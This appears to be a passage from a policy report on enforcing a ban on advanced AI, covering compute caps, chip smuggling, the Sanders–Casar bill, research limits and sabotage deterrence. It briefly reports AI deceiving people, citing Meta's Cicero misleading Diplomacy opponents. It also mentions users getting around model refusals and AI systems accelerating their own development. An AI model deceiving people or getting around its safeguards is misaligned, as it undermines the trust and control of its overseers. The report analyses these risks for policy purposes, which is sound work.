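| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI, best guess | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Governments could respond by lowering the limit. To keep out the same capabilities for five years at the threefold rate, they would have to cut it from 10^24 to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in four months. At the sixfold rate, they would have to cut it to about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, or less than four days' work for one chip. Inspectors would then be looking for individual chips instead of data centres. In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) thinks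 continued algorithmic progress would probably make it unworkable eventually to control AI by limiting computing power. His example is a catastrophically dangerous model that someone could train on a single consumer graphics card.

### Would a ban slow the research as well?

All the rates in the table come from an industry that was free to publish, well funded and using more computing every year. The computing used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A ban would stop that growth, and some evidence suggests that algorithmic progress depends on such growth.

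Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without well-known innovations to see how much computing each one saved. Earlier estimates implied that innovations had cut the computing needed by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, the innovations they tested cut it by a factor of less than 10 in total, and they estimated that others from the literature contributed less than another factor of 10. They attribute the gap to a few innovations that save more as models grow. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about an eighth of the computing of its predecessor to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a more demanding one.

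They estimate that two changes of this sort, the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and data, account for 88 per cent of the progress they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. If they are right, much of the progress that seemed to come from new ideas came from a few old ones that helped more as training runs got bigger. A cap on training runs would then stop those gains from growing. However, their largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, and they had to extrapolate to 10^23. Epoch AI also points out that they did not run experiments on better data or later stages of training.

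*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme version of this idea, in which a better algorithm adds nothing until developers have enough computing power to exploit it. Under that assumption, even a sudden, large improvement in algorithms, such as AI researchers might produce, would not help a developer whose computing power was fixed.

Researchers can, however, make many discoveries with little computing power. The experiments in the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in a little over a day. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimated the computing power used to develop each one and found that about half would have been possible under a limit of eight H100s, half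 of what the MIRI draft would let anyone own without monitoring. He concluded that caps on computing alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

His method could err in either direction. It counts only published experiments, leaving out failed attempts and later tests at full size, so each innovation probably took more computing than he estimates. But people short of computing would use it more carefully and look for different kinds of improvement. The computing used to develop new innovations has also been growing about 2.5 times a year. If that continues to 2028, the typical innovation will need around 1,000 H100s, and a cap would restrict research more than it would have in the past.

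*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also finds that many improvements work at any scale, and concludes that progress could continue under hardware controls. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), however, attributes gains at the frontier mostly to computing power, which grew nearly 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the industry improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. It finds that technical progress had its largest effects on models below the frontier. A ban might therefore stall the most capable models while smaller, cheaper ones kept improving.

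Because of this, the MIRI draft restricts research as well as training. Barnett thinks any halt longer than a few months would need such restrictions. He also thinks enforcers would have an advantage because so few people can advance frontier AI that a government would struggle to recruit them for a secret project without anyone noticing. That advantage would disappear if AI systems could do the research, since they could work on chips whose owners had permission only to run existing models.

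A ban that covered both training and research would very likely slow algorithmic progress, but nobody has measured by how much, and any figure would be a guess. No government has ever stopped large training runs, and computing and algorithms improved together in the historical data, so their effects are hard to separate. Epoch AI lists how a computing shortage would affect researchers among the open questions.

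### What export controls show about leaking chips

The closest real test of the second pressure, the diversion of chips, is the American attempt to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences for such exports. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a Center for a New American Security report, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months.

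The central estimate of 140,000 chips is less than 1 per cent of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips now in the world. A loss of that size may be tolerable for an export control meant to slow a rival, but it would be serious for a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. If the 140,000 chips were all H100s in one place, they could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in three weeks.

Court cases give firmer numbers, though they cover only what investigators found:

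| Date | Case | Amount | Outcome when announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Singapore: fraud case over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips | $390 million | Three men charged |
| November 2025 | Florida: exports of Nvidia A100s, an older model, to China | 400 chips | Four people charged; agents stopped two later shipments |
| December 2025 | Texas: exports and attempted exports of H100s and H200s | At least $160 million | A company and its owner pleaded guilty; agents seized more than $50 million in chips and cash |
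| March 2026 | New York: servers allegedly diverted to China by people linked to the manufacturer Super Micro | At least $510 million in a few weeks of 2025 | Three people charged, including a co-founder; the company was not |

If each chip cost about $31,000, the Texas case involved roughly 5,000 chips. The Florida case was much smaller, but its 400 A100s could still perform 10^24 FLOP in less than eight months.

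Few people police these rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, had a budget of about $191 million in 2025, not much more than the value of the goods in the Texas case. It had one export control officer for South-East Asia and Australia, according to Grunewald and Fist. Congress raised the budget to about $235 million for 2026, which is still little money for enforcing controls that cover every kind of sensitive technology and many countries besides China.

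The largest known leak came through the chipmaker TSMC rather than through smuggled Nvidia chips. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, estimated in March 2025 that the Chinese company Huawei had used intermediaries to obtain more than two million AI processor dies, the pieces of silicon inside chips, from TSMC. The inspectors whom the MIRI draft would place in chip factories would have a much better chance of noticing an order that large.

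Location checks could help with chips that have already left the factory. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to include a way to verify their location. Nvidia has since developed location software that customers can choose to install. Barnett argues that a treaty would need the checks to be permanently on and resistant to tampering, because an owner who wants to cheat could otherwise turn them off.

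Washington has also repeatedly changed its mind about which chips to keep out of China. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. It reversed that decision in July, and in August it agreed to allow sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. On 8 December, the day the Justice Department announced the Texas case, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent going to the government. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued rules that capped those sales at half the volume sold in the United States. Chinese officials, who wanted companies to buy domestic chips, discouraged some of the permitted purchases. By November the Commerce Department was tightening access again. Licensed sales at least leave records, so inspectors under a later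 treaty would find those chips more easily than smuggled ones.

The export controls are a poor model for a treaty in one important respect, because China never agreed to them and has no reason to help enforce them. So once a chip crosses the border, the American authorities cannot reach it, and its new owner can use it openly in an ordinary data centre. If China had joined a ban, its own police would be looking for undeclared chips, and buyers would have to hide them for as long as they ran. Smuggling would be riskier, and the chips would be worth less to most buyers. This argument fails if the government itself is cheating, as the Soviet government did with biological weapons, because its police would then protect the hidden chips.

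An agreement could also make some current controls unnecessary. The United States restricts chip exports to more than a dozen countries, and Baker and colleagues note that these restrictions block harmless uses along with military ones. If inspectors could check how buyers used their chips, suppliers could sell to those countries under supervision. Barnett's 2025 study suggests that export controls do little to slow China's research, since most innovations have needed fewer chips than Chinese laboratories already own.

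### Training spread over many sites

Counting chips at large sites works less well if developers can train a model across many small ones. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which a developer splits a run among several computing clusters, from decentralised training, in which a community of contributors pools its hardware. Decentralised training is harder to police, because inspectors can still find the sites of a company that links several huge data centres.

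Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the largest decentralised training runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the computing used to train the leading models. Decentralised runs had been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI does not expect these networks to gather enough chips to do so this decade. Slow connections between sites also waste computing. A rough extrapolation suggests that a run spread over 10,000 sites would need six times as many operations as a run at a single site.

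Those runs are much closer to a treaty limit of 10^24 FLOP than to the frontier, though, and the largest was already within a factor of two of the limit. The biggest active network that Epoch AI found in December 2025 was performing about 9 × 10^17 useful operations per second, enough to reach the limit in 13 days. Under the MIRI draft, all the chips in such a network would count as one cluster and would have to move to a monitored site. Today's networks are also easy to find because they recruit contributors in public. A secret network would need either a single owner with many hidden chips or many people who kept quiet.

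Barnett suggests several countermeasures, including limits on the memory of unmonitored clusters, a smaller permitted cluster size and help from internet providers in spotting suspicious traffic. Most would extend monitoring to more people. Experts disagree about how much effectiveness chip controls would lose. Kryś and colleagues think that export controls and some other measures would remain relevant, while *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that, if distributed training keeps growing, authorities could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier training by physical means.

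### Models that are already public

Chip limits work best before a model has been trained. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running the finished model takes only a few. The parameters, or weights, of the leading open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Once thousands of people have downloaded them, no authority can recall the copies.

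Even an unreleased model is hard to get rid of. Ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and saves earlier versions, and Barnett considers it an unsolved problem to prove to another government that every copy is gone. He considers algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. He thinks untracked chips are difficult to recover, but that governments could fix a faulty monitoring system or change their minds about inspections. He therefore wants governments to start tracking hardware before they decide whether to stop development.

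Barnett does not consider the existing models catastrophically dangerous, but they could reduce the computing needed for later violations. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, the small model kept 97 per cent of the large one's performance using 3 per cent as much computing for training. Distillation mainly helps developers catch up, since it does not by itself produce a model more capable than the one it learned from.

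People can also continue training a published model directly. Sixteen unmonitored H100s would take about six months to reach 10^23 FLOP, the MIRI draft's separate limit on such training.

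## What could a government do to its own AI developers?

A treaty on AI would apply to companies and engineers mainly through national law. An inspector who finds undeclared chips can order them switched off, but a prosecutor needs a definition of the forbidden system, proof that the defendant's system meets it, and evidence of what the defendant knew. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the American bill sponsored by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, shows how hard it is to meet all three requirements.

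The office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced the bill on 3 September 2026, and the sponsors introduced it on 23 September as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* gives the date of the announcement as the date of introduction. The dates matter because the sponsors described superintelligence differently on the two occasions.

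### Defining superintelligence for a court

The summary that Sanders and Casar published with the announcement covers systems that at least match human performance. Their later press release, republished in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, raises the threshold to AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". Both versions also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government.

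The new wording makes it less likely that the permanent ban would cover models already on sale. A model that matched a typical lawyer, programmer and translator might have met the first definition, but under the second it would have to beat people in most fields. Neither version specifies which people to compare it with. A system could outperform the average adult on nine tests out of ten and still lose to the best specialist on all ten. A court would also have to decide what counts as a domain, since treating chess, Go and shogi as three domains rather than one could change whether a system beats people in most of them.

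The part about disempowering humanity raises a different difficulty, because nobody can directly test whether a system could overthrow a government. Prosecutors would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as simulated cyberattacks or tests of planning and persuasion, and expert witnesses would disagree about what the results meant.

ControlAI's draft of the British bill depends entirely on a test of this sort, namely whether a system could defeat the armed forces, the police or other public authorities. Judges would not have to define intelligence, and the test fits the harm that supporters fear. But it makes a system's legality depend on the strength of the country's defences. A model that could break into police computers in January might be lawful in June only because the police had updated their software. Much of the best evidence would also be secret, because a public trial would show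 attackers where the defences were weak.

*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported, on the day Alex Sobel presented the bill, that the British government preferred a narrower approach and was exploring measures aimed at specific national security risks. The second reading scheduled for 13 November did not guarantee a debate, because the Commons takes private members' bills in order on certain Fridays and often runs out of time.

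### What the American bill would forbid before superintelligence exists

A law that applied only once someone had built a superintelligence would come too late, so the American bill also bans systems that show a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". According to Del Schlangen, a critic of the bill writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. They include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and changing the system's own functions.

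A system with even one of these traits would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy, including for use inside a company. Internal use matters because developers often work with their best models for weeks or months before releasing them, and a law that applied only after release would miss that period.

Once the bill's separate pause on advanced AI ended, companies would submit their plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before development and need final approval before releasing a model to the public, according to Roll Call. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could also order dangerous systems disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled.

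The sponsors' summaries give no FLOP figure for the pause. A trigger of 10^25 FLOP would match the training threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. About 2,900 H100s could complete such a run in 100 days if each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. At that level, the pause would spare most universities and small companies but cover developers well behind the leaders.

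A training threshold and a list of traits would also catch different models. A model trained on biological data with 10^24 FLOP might help someone design a pathogen, while a much larger one might show none of the listed traits. One advantage of the threshold is that developers can calculate how much compute a model will use before they train it. They usually can't tell whether it can deceive people or speed up research until after training, when they may already have committed an offence by creating it.

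### Prison and dissolution

According to Tom's Guide, company decision-makers and people working independently of any company could face up to 20 years in prison for recklessly violating the law. The penalty would therefore cover an engineer working alone but might not cover a junior employee following instructions.

In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Under this standard, a prosecutor would only have to prove that an executive knew there was a serious chance of building a forbidden system and went ahead. The standard suits AI because developers cannot fully predict what their models will do. If the law required intent, almost any developer could say that a model's abilities came as a surprise.

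But the standard could also discourage candour. Several heads of AI companies have said publicly that their technology may become dangerous, and a prosecutor could use such statements to show that these executives knew the risk. Their lawyers would probably advise them to say less, and perhaps to test less.

Sanders and Casar describe the prison term as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is loose, since federal law sets a minimum of 25 years for knowingly making an atomic weapon. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is a closer match, since it also has a maximum of 20 years, but only for wilful violations.

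Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk describes this as legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. The government could also seize intellectual property and other assets connected with the violation.

Prosecutors might hesitate to use such a drastic penalty. In 2002 a conviction for obstructing justice put the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which had about 28,000 employees in the United States, out of business. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, too late to save the firm. Dissolving a large AI company would also cut off its customers, which might include hospitals and government agencies, and it would not remove the danger by itself. The staff could take their knowledge to a competitor, and the government would still have to find and destroy every copy of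 the model. Officials would probably use milder powers more often, such as withdrawing a company's authorisation or ordering changes to a model.

### Would the ban cover today's AI?

Schlangen's main objection is that the precursor clause would outlaw systems that the leading companies already have. His best evidence comes from the sponsors, who stated in their September release that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list. If the sponsors are right, several companies would be in violation on the day the ban took effect.

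He also cites an assessment published in early November by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. According to Reason, METR found that Anthropic's models had recently been improving at clearly defined tasks roughly twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

If the earlier rate of improvement is 1 and the new rate is 2, and AI accounts for more than half of the increase, then the rate without AI's contribution to the speed-up would be below 1.5. Anthropic would then be improving its models more than a third faster than it would without that contribution. This assumes that the effects of the different causes add up, and it concerns tasks with clear instructions and a clear measure of success. Choosing which problems to work on is a large part of research and is harder to measure.

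People could reasonably disagree about whether that is enough to "greatly accelerate" research. Schlangen accepts this, but points out that the bill also bans the capacity to "automate" research, with no requirement that the effect be large. A court might still read "automate" narrowly and decide that a model automates AI research only when it can do most of the job, just as a calculator automates arithmetic but not accountancy.

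Other listed traits could cover much less advanced systems. In 2022 Meta built Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy, and it sometimes misled its human opponents. Few people would call Cicero a step toward superintelligence, but it had the capacity to deceive humans if that trait is read broadly.

Defendants could also argue that the law was too vague to enforce. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the part of a sentencing law that covered crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had been assessing that risk by imagining a typical version of the crime. The Court had less trouble with laws that apply such a standard to what a defendant actually did. An AI case would involve a real system, which helps the government, but the court might still have to predict what that system "could lead to". Prosecutors would be less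 exposed to a vagueness challenge if they relied on one of the six listed traits.

The sponsors say the bill is meant partly to affect existing AI capabilities. In the September release, Casar promised to "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans. He told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call. Under the sponsors' plan, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model by altering it.

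This answers the charge that the sponsors overlooked today's models, but it depends on whether developers can remove the capabilities in question. They can train a model to refuse requests about weapons, although determined users often find ways around such refusals. The ability to speed up AI research is harder to separate out, because it consists largely of writing code and analysing experiments, which customers pay for. A company ordered to remove it might have to withdraw its product.

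At least one group that shares the sponsors' concerns has objected to the bill's breadth. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach", Roll Call reported.

### A narrower law on self-improvement

Casar has since proposed a smaller bill. In November he posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems. He told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on the subject should be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. When asked how it would work, he referred to the larger bill, which, according to Reason, uses the term only once and never defines it.

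The effect of a ban on recursive self-improvement would depend largely on how the law defined the term. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes it as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. Under that definition, a company might comply by having an employee approve each step, even if she barely understood it. A law covering any AI that helps build better AI would ban the coding assistants that AI researchers already use.

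Legislators could instead regulate particular practices, for example by requiring a person to review every change to training code, or by limiting how much computing AI systems may use for experiments they plan themselves. Such rules would be clearer than a ban on a capability, but officials could not enforce them from outside the company. AI systems doing research run on the same chips as those answering customers' questions, and their electricity use may look much the same. Someone would have to read the company's records or work in its offices.

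A narrower law would also leave gaps. It would cover the route to superintelligence that worries Casar most, but it would not ban a model that could help design a biological weapon.

### Restricting what people may study

The MIRI draft treaty would restrict human researchers as well as AI systems. Scher and colleagues define restricted research to include methods that make frontier AI more capable or cheaper to develop, and the design of better AI chips. They also include training methods that work across scattered sites or on consumer hardware, because these would make compliance harder to verify. The treaty's technical body would sort restricted research into work that governments must monitor and work that they must ban.

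In each country, a national agency would tell researchers the rules and punish those who broke them. The agency would also run a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. If someone trying to speed up weather forecasts found a method that halved the cost of training language models, she would be expected to report it and not publish it.

International officials would check that countries were enforcing the rules. They could interview people who had worked on restricted subjects or were working on related ones, and keep track of where those people lived and worked. They could also place auditors permanently in high-risk organisations, such as former AI companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already does something similar by stationing resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. But while a nuclear inspector can compare a valve with its specification, an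 AI auditor would have to judge whether an experiment on a small model was harmless or was the first step toward a better training method.

Whistleblowers could fill some of the gaps, because a colleague is more likely than an auditor to know what an experiment is for. The MIRI draft's offer of asylum is meant for people who expose a government, but employees reporting their own company mainly need protection from dismissal. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks. A ban would need to protect a wider group that includes researchers, since they are the most likely to see forbidden research.

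Some AI company employees would probably be willing to report violations. Employees at leading AI companies have endorsed the Sanders bill, according to the Los Angeles Times. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, argued that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people shouldn't take the gamble. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course. A company would have trouble keeping everyone with such views away from secret research, though it could try to hire only people who disagreed.

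### Why ideas are harder to police than chips

Inspectors can at least count chips and find that some are missing, but they have no comparable record for ideas. Nobody knows how many useful training methods remain to be found, so an agency that discovers no violations cannot tell whether researchers are obeying or hiding their work.

Punishment also achieves less against research than against hardware. Police who seize a hidden cluster stop its owner from using it, but if they imprison a researcher, she and everyone she told still know what she discovered. A method described in a few pages can reach another country in seconds. The research may also leave little evidence. Eight people wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, and Barnett estimates that about half of the innovations he studied needed no more than eight H100s, so many discoveries could come from a group too small for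 chip monitoring to detect.

But research depends on other people. Scientists learn from publications and conferences, and most need a salary and equipment. A government can close laboratories, end grants and stop journals from publishing restricted work, even if it never catches anyone working in private. Someone with a promising idea must also test it on larger models, since small experiments often give misleading results. That requires chips, so research rules and hardware limits would support each other.

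The case of the Chinese scientist He Jiankui shows that research restrictions can lead to punishment without preventing the research. In 2018 he announced that he had edited the genes of human embryos and that twin girls had been born. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. The authorities had failed to stop the experiment, and they acted after journalists and He himself had made it public. Under an AI ban, a researcher who wanted recognition would also risk exposure and punishment, but one who worked for a secretive company or government could be paid without ever publishing.

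The restrictions would have drawbacks even if they worked. Officials would monitor the movements of people not suspected of a crime. Developers could challenge the rules as limits on free speech. Some safety research would also become harder, because understanding how a model works can help people make it more capable.

### How quickly could a government switch a model off?

A criminal trial takes months or years. If a model turned out to be dangerous, a government would want to stop it within hours.

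In 2023 an Italian regulator used existing law to stop a leading AI service in about a day. On 30 March the country's data protection authority used emergency powers under European privacy law to order OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day. It restored the service four weeks later, on 28 April, after giving users more information and control over their data and adding an age check.

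American officials already have some powers they could use without a new law. The Commerce Department can require a licence for exporting a product by sending the manufacturer a letter, as it did with Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025. Such a letter can halt foreign sales at once but does not stop anyone from using the product in the United States. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies, that made companies report training runs above 10^26 operations. The order did not stop any training, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Sanders bill would create an explicit power to shut down systems in the United States, and a later president could not cancel that power by executive order.

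Trump may have tried something faster with Anthropic in 2026. In the House of Lords on 16 June, a minister said that Britain's AI Security Institute had examined the company's Mythos and Fable models before their release. The next speaker said that Trump had given Anthropic a deadline of less than 90 minutes, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The remark may refer to a suspension of Claude Fable 5, but a remark in a foreign parliament is weak evidence. It does not establish whether there was a formal order, what law it relied on, or how long any suspension lasted and how it ended.

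The Italian order worked quickly because ChatGPT ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, and the company chose to comply. The order did not stop OpenAI from training new models or using its existing ones internally, because those activities took place outside Italy, where the Italian authorities could not enforce a halt.

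## What could states do to a country that refuses the ban?

A government can order its own companies to stop developing advanced AI, but it has no such authority over another country. If a state stays out of a ban, leaves it or openly breaks it, other states can offer rewards, withhold chips, impose sanctions, sabotage the programme or bomb it.

The MIRI draft allows all of these. Under Article XI, a country that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation within five days. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what Article XII calls Protective Actions. These include "cyber operations to sabotage AI development, interdiction or seizure of covered chip clusters" and "military actions to disable or destroy AI hardware".

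Scher and colleagues expect nearly every country to join once the United States and China have done so. They think the next-closest country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if those two stopped and nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, so slow methods of enforcement would have roughly that long to work. These methods might come too late against a state that already owns 29,000 H100s, because it could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 100 days.

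### Rewards and the denial of chips

Rewards are the mildest tool. Scher and colleagues suggest offering reluctant states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A country with no frontier AI company would give up little by accepting, but one that hopes to lead the world in AI would want far more. It could also take the benefits and continue developing advanced AI in secret.

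In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The freeze lasted about eight years under international inspection. It collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, the other route to a bomb. The deal did delay the plutonium work that inspectors were monitoring.

Withholding chips is a harsher measure. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a second version of MIRI's treaty that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Article VI applies "a presumption of denial" to sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members. Members would also need permission to sell non-members any other chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which includes the processors in phones and laptops. These controls could therefore harm a country's whole electronics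 industry as well as its AI companies.

The effect on an AI programme would depend on what chips the country already owned. A state with few could not begin a frontier run. A state with a large stock could keep training until the chips wore out, which takes several years. It could also smuggle in chips, as buyers have done under American export controls, or build its own factories, though that takes a long time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the existing chips and their supply chain disappeared, a country might need a decade or more to build what it needed. Their draft leaves both in place, and they accept that this shortens the warning the coalition would get.

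### Do sanctions work?

Except in an emergency, members would try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before using force. Sanctions would make an AI programme more expensive and cut the companies involved off from foreign customers and suppliers, but they would not stop chips that were already running. Visa bans might help the programme by keeping its researchers at home.

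The most widely cited evidence on sanctions is the third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), in which Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Elliott and Barbara Oegg examined 204 episodes since the First World War and judged 34 per cent successful. The success rate was 51 per cent when the goal was a modest change of policy and about 30 per cent when it was a major one. Giving up superintelligence would be a major change for any country that was close to building it.

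The political scientist Robert Pape reached a far lower figure in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997). He re-examined the 115 cases in the previous edition, of which Hufbauer and his co-authors had counted 40 as successes, and accepted only five, about 4 per cent of the total. He concluded that force or the threat of it had decided the outcome in 18 of the 40. In eight he found no evidence that the target had conceded. Six were not economic sanctions by his definition, and three were too unclear to classify.

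The two sides measured different things. Hufbauer and his co-authors scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the target had conceded, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions had contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success, so sanctions backed by military force could qualify. Pape asked whether sanctions could replace military force, and he credited them only when nothing else explained the result better. Under the MIRI draft, sanctions would come with the threat of sabotage and bombing, so the higher figure is closer to what the drafters intend. Pape's figure is the better guide for a coalition that would never carry out the threat.

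Even successful sanctions can be too slow. The Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme in December 2006, and Iran accepted strict limits in July 2015. In between, Iran expanded its stock of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from a few hundred to about 19,000.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that powerful states will sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects whether or not a treaty allows it. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time.

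The theory has three main premises. A state that alone possessed superintelligence could dominate all the others, or could lose control of it and destroy them along with itself. Rivals would rather risk a conflict than accept either outcome. They are also able to act, because frontier AI depends on huge, visible and poorly protected data centres. If all three premises hold, a government that bids for dominance should expect its rivals to stop the project before it is finished, and so has reason not to try.

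The attacks would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the other side a chance to back down. To keep the stand-off stable, Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to discuss in advance what would provoke an attack, to avoid fortifying their data centres, and to let each other verify what they are doing.

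MAIM is narrower than a ban because it targets only bids for dominance, not other frontier development. But Article XII relies on the same threat, so most objections to MAIM also apply to enforcing a treaty.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research, is a usable red line. They add that a vague line can still deter. For example, the United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested the limit.

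MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this line comes too late, because once a fleet of AI systems is doing the research, rivals may have only days or weeks to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja think they would have months or years, which is what most projections suggest. Nobody has observed such a process, so neither estimate deserves much confidence. The gradual version of the problem is already easier to see. METR attributes most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's models to the use of AI in research, and there was no single day when a rival clearly should have acted.

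AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would struggle to track a rival's progress reliably. MIRI adds that MAIM is circular on this point, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but a state needs inspections to know when to make the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but it doesn't make a rival's project easier to monitor.

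**Dispersed and protected data centres.** Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so after an attack they can resume from the last good one. They can also rebuild, move the work, spread it over many sites or put it underground. MIRI reports that American and Chinese teams in war games routinely sabotaged each other's AI projects, but that its author had not yet seen sabotage halt development. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres produce too much heat to hide underground easily, and that protecting them would take time and money a country needed for the race. They argue that sabotage is useful even if it only slows a rival.

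*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary for the research organisation RAND, raises a more basic difficulty, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that defies the threat loses, at worst, the AI programme it would have lost by giving in.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a government values superintelligence at V, the project costs C, and sabotage would stop it with probability p. Going ahead is worth (1 − p)V − C on average, and giving up is worth nothing, so the threat deters only if

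p > 1 − C/V

If the government thinks the prize is worth 100 times the cost of the project, sabotage has to succeed more than 99 per cent of the time to deter it. If the attack that stops the project also does the country damage as great as the prize, the required probability drops to just under 50 per cent. These numbers are invented, and cautious leaders might give up at much lower odds. But the example illustrates why MIRI expects that sabotage alone would not be enough and that states would end up threatening wider punishment, which is more likely to start a war. If leaders come to believe that nobody can control superintelligence, its value to them becomes negative, and they have no reason to build it even if nobody threatens them.

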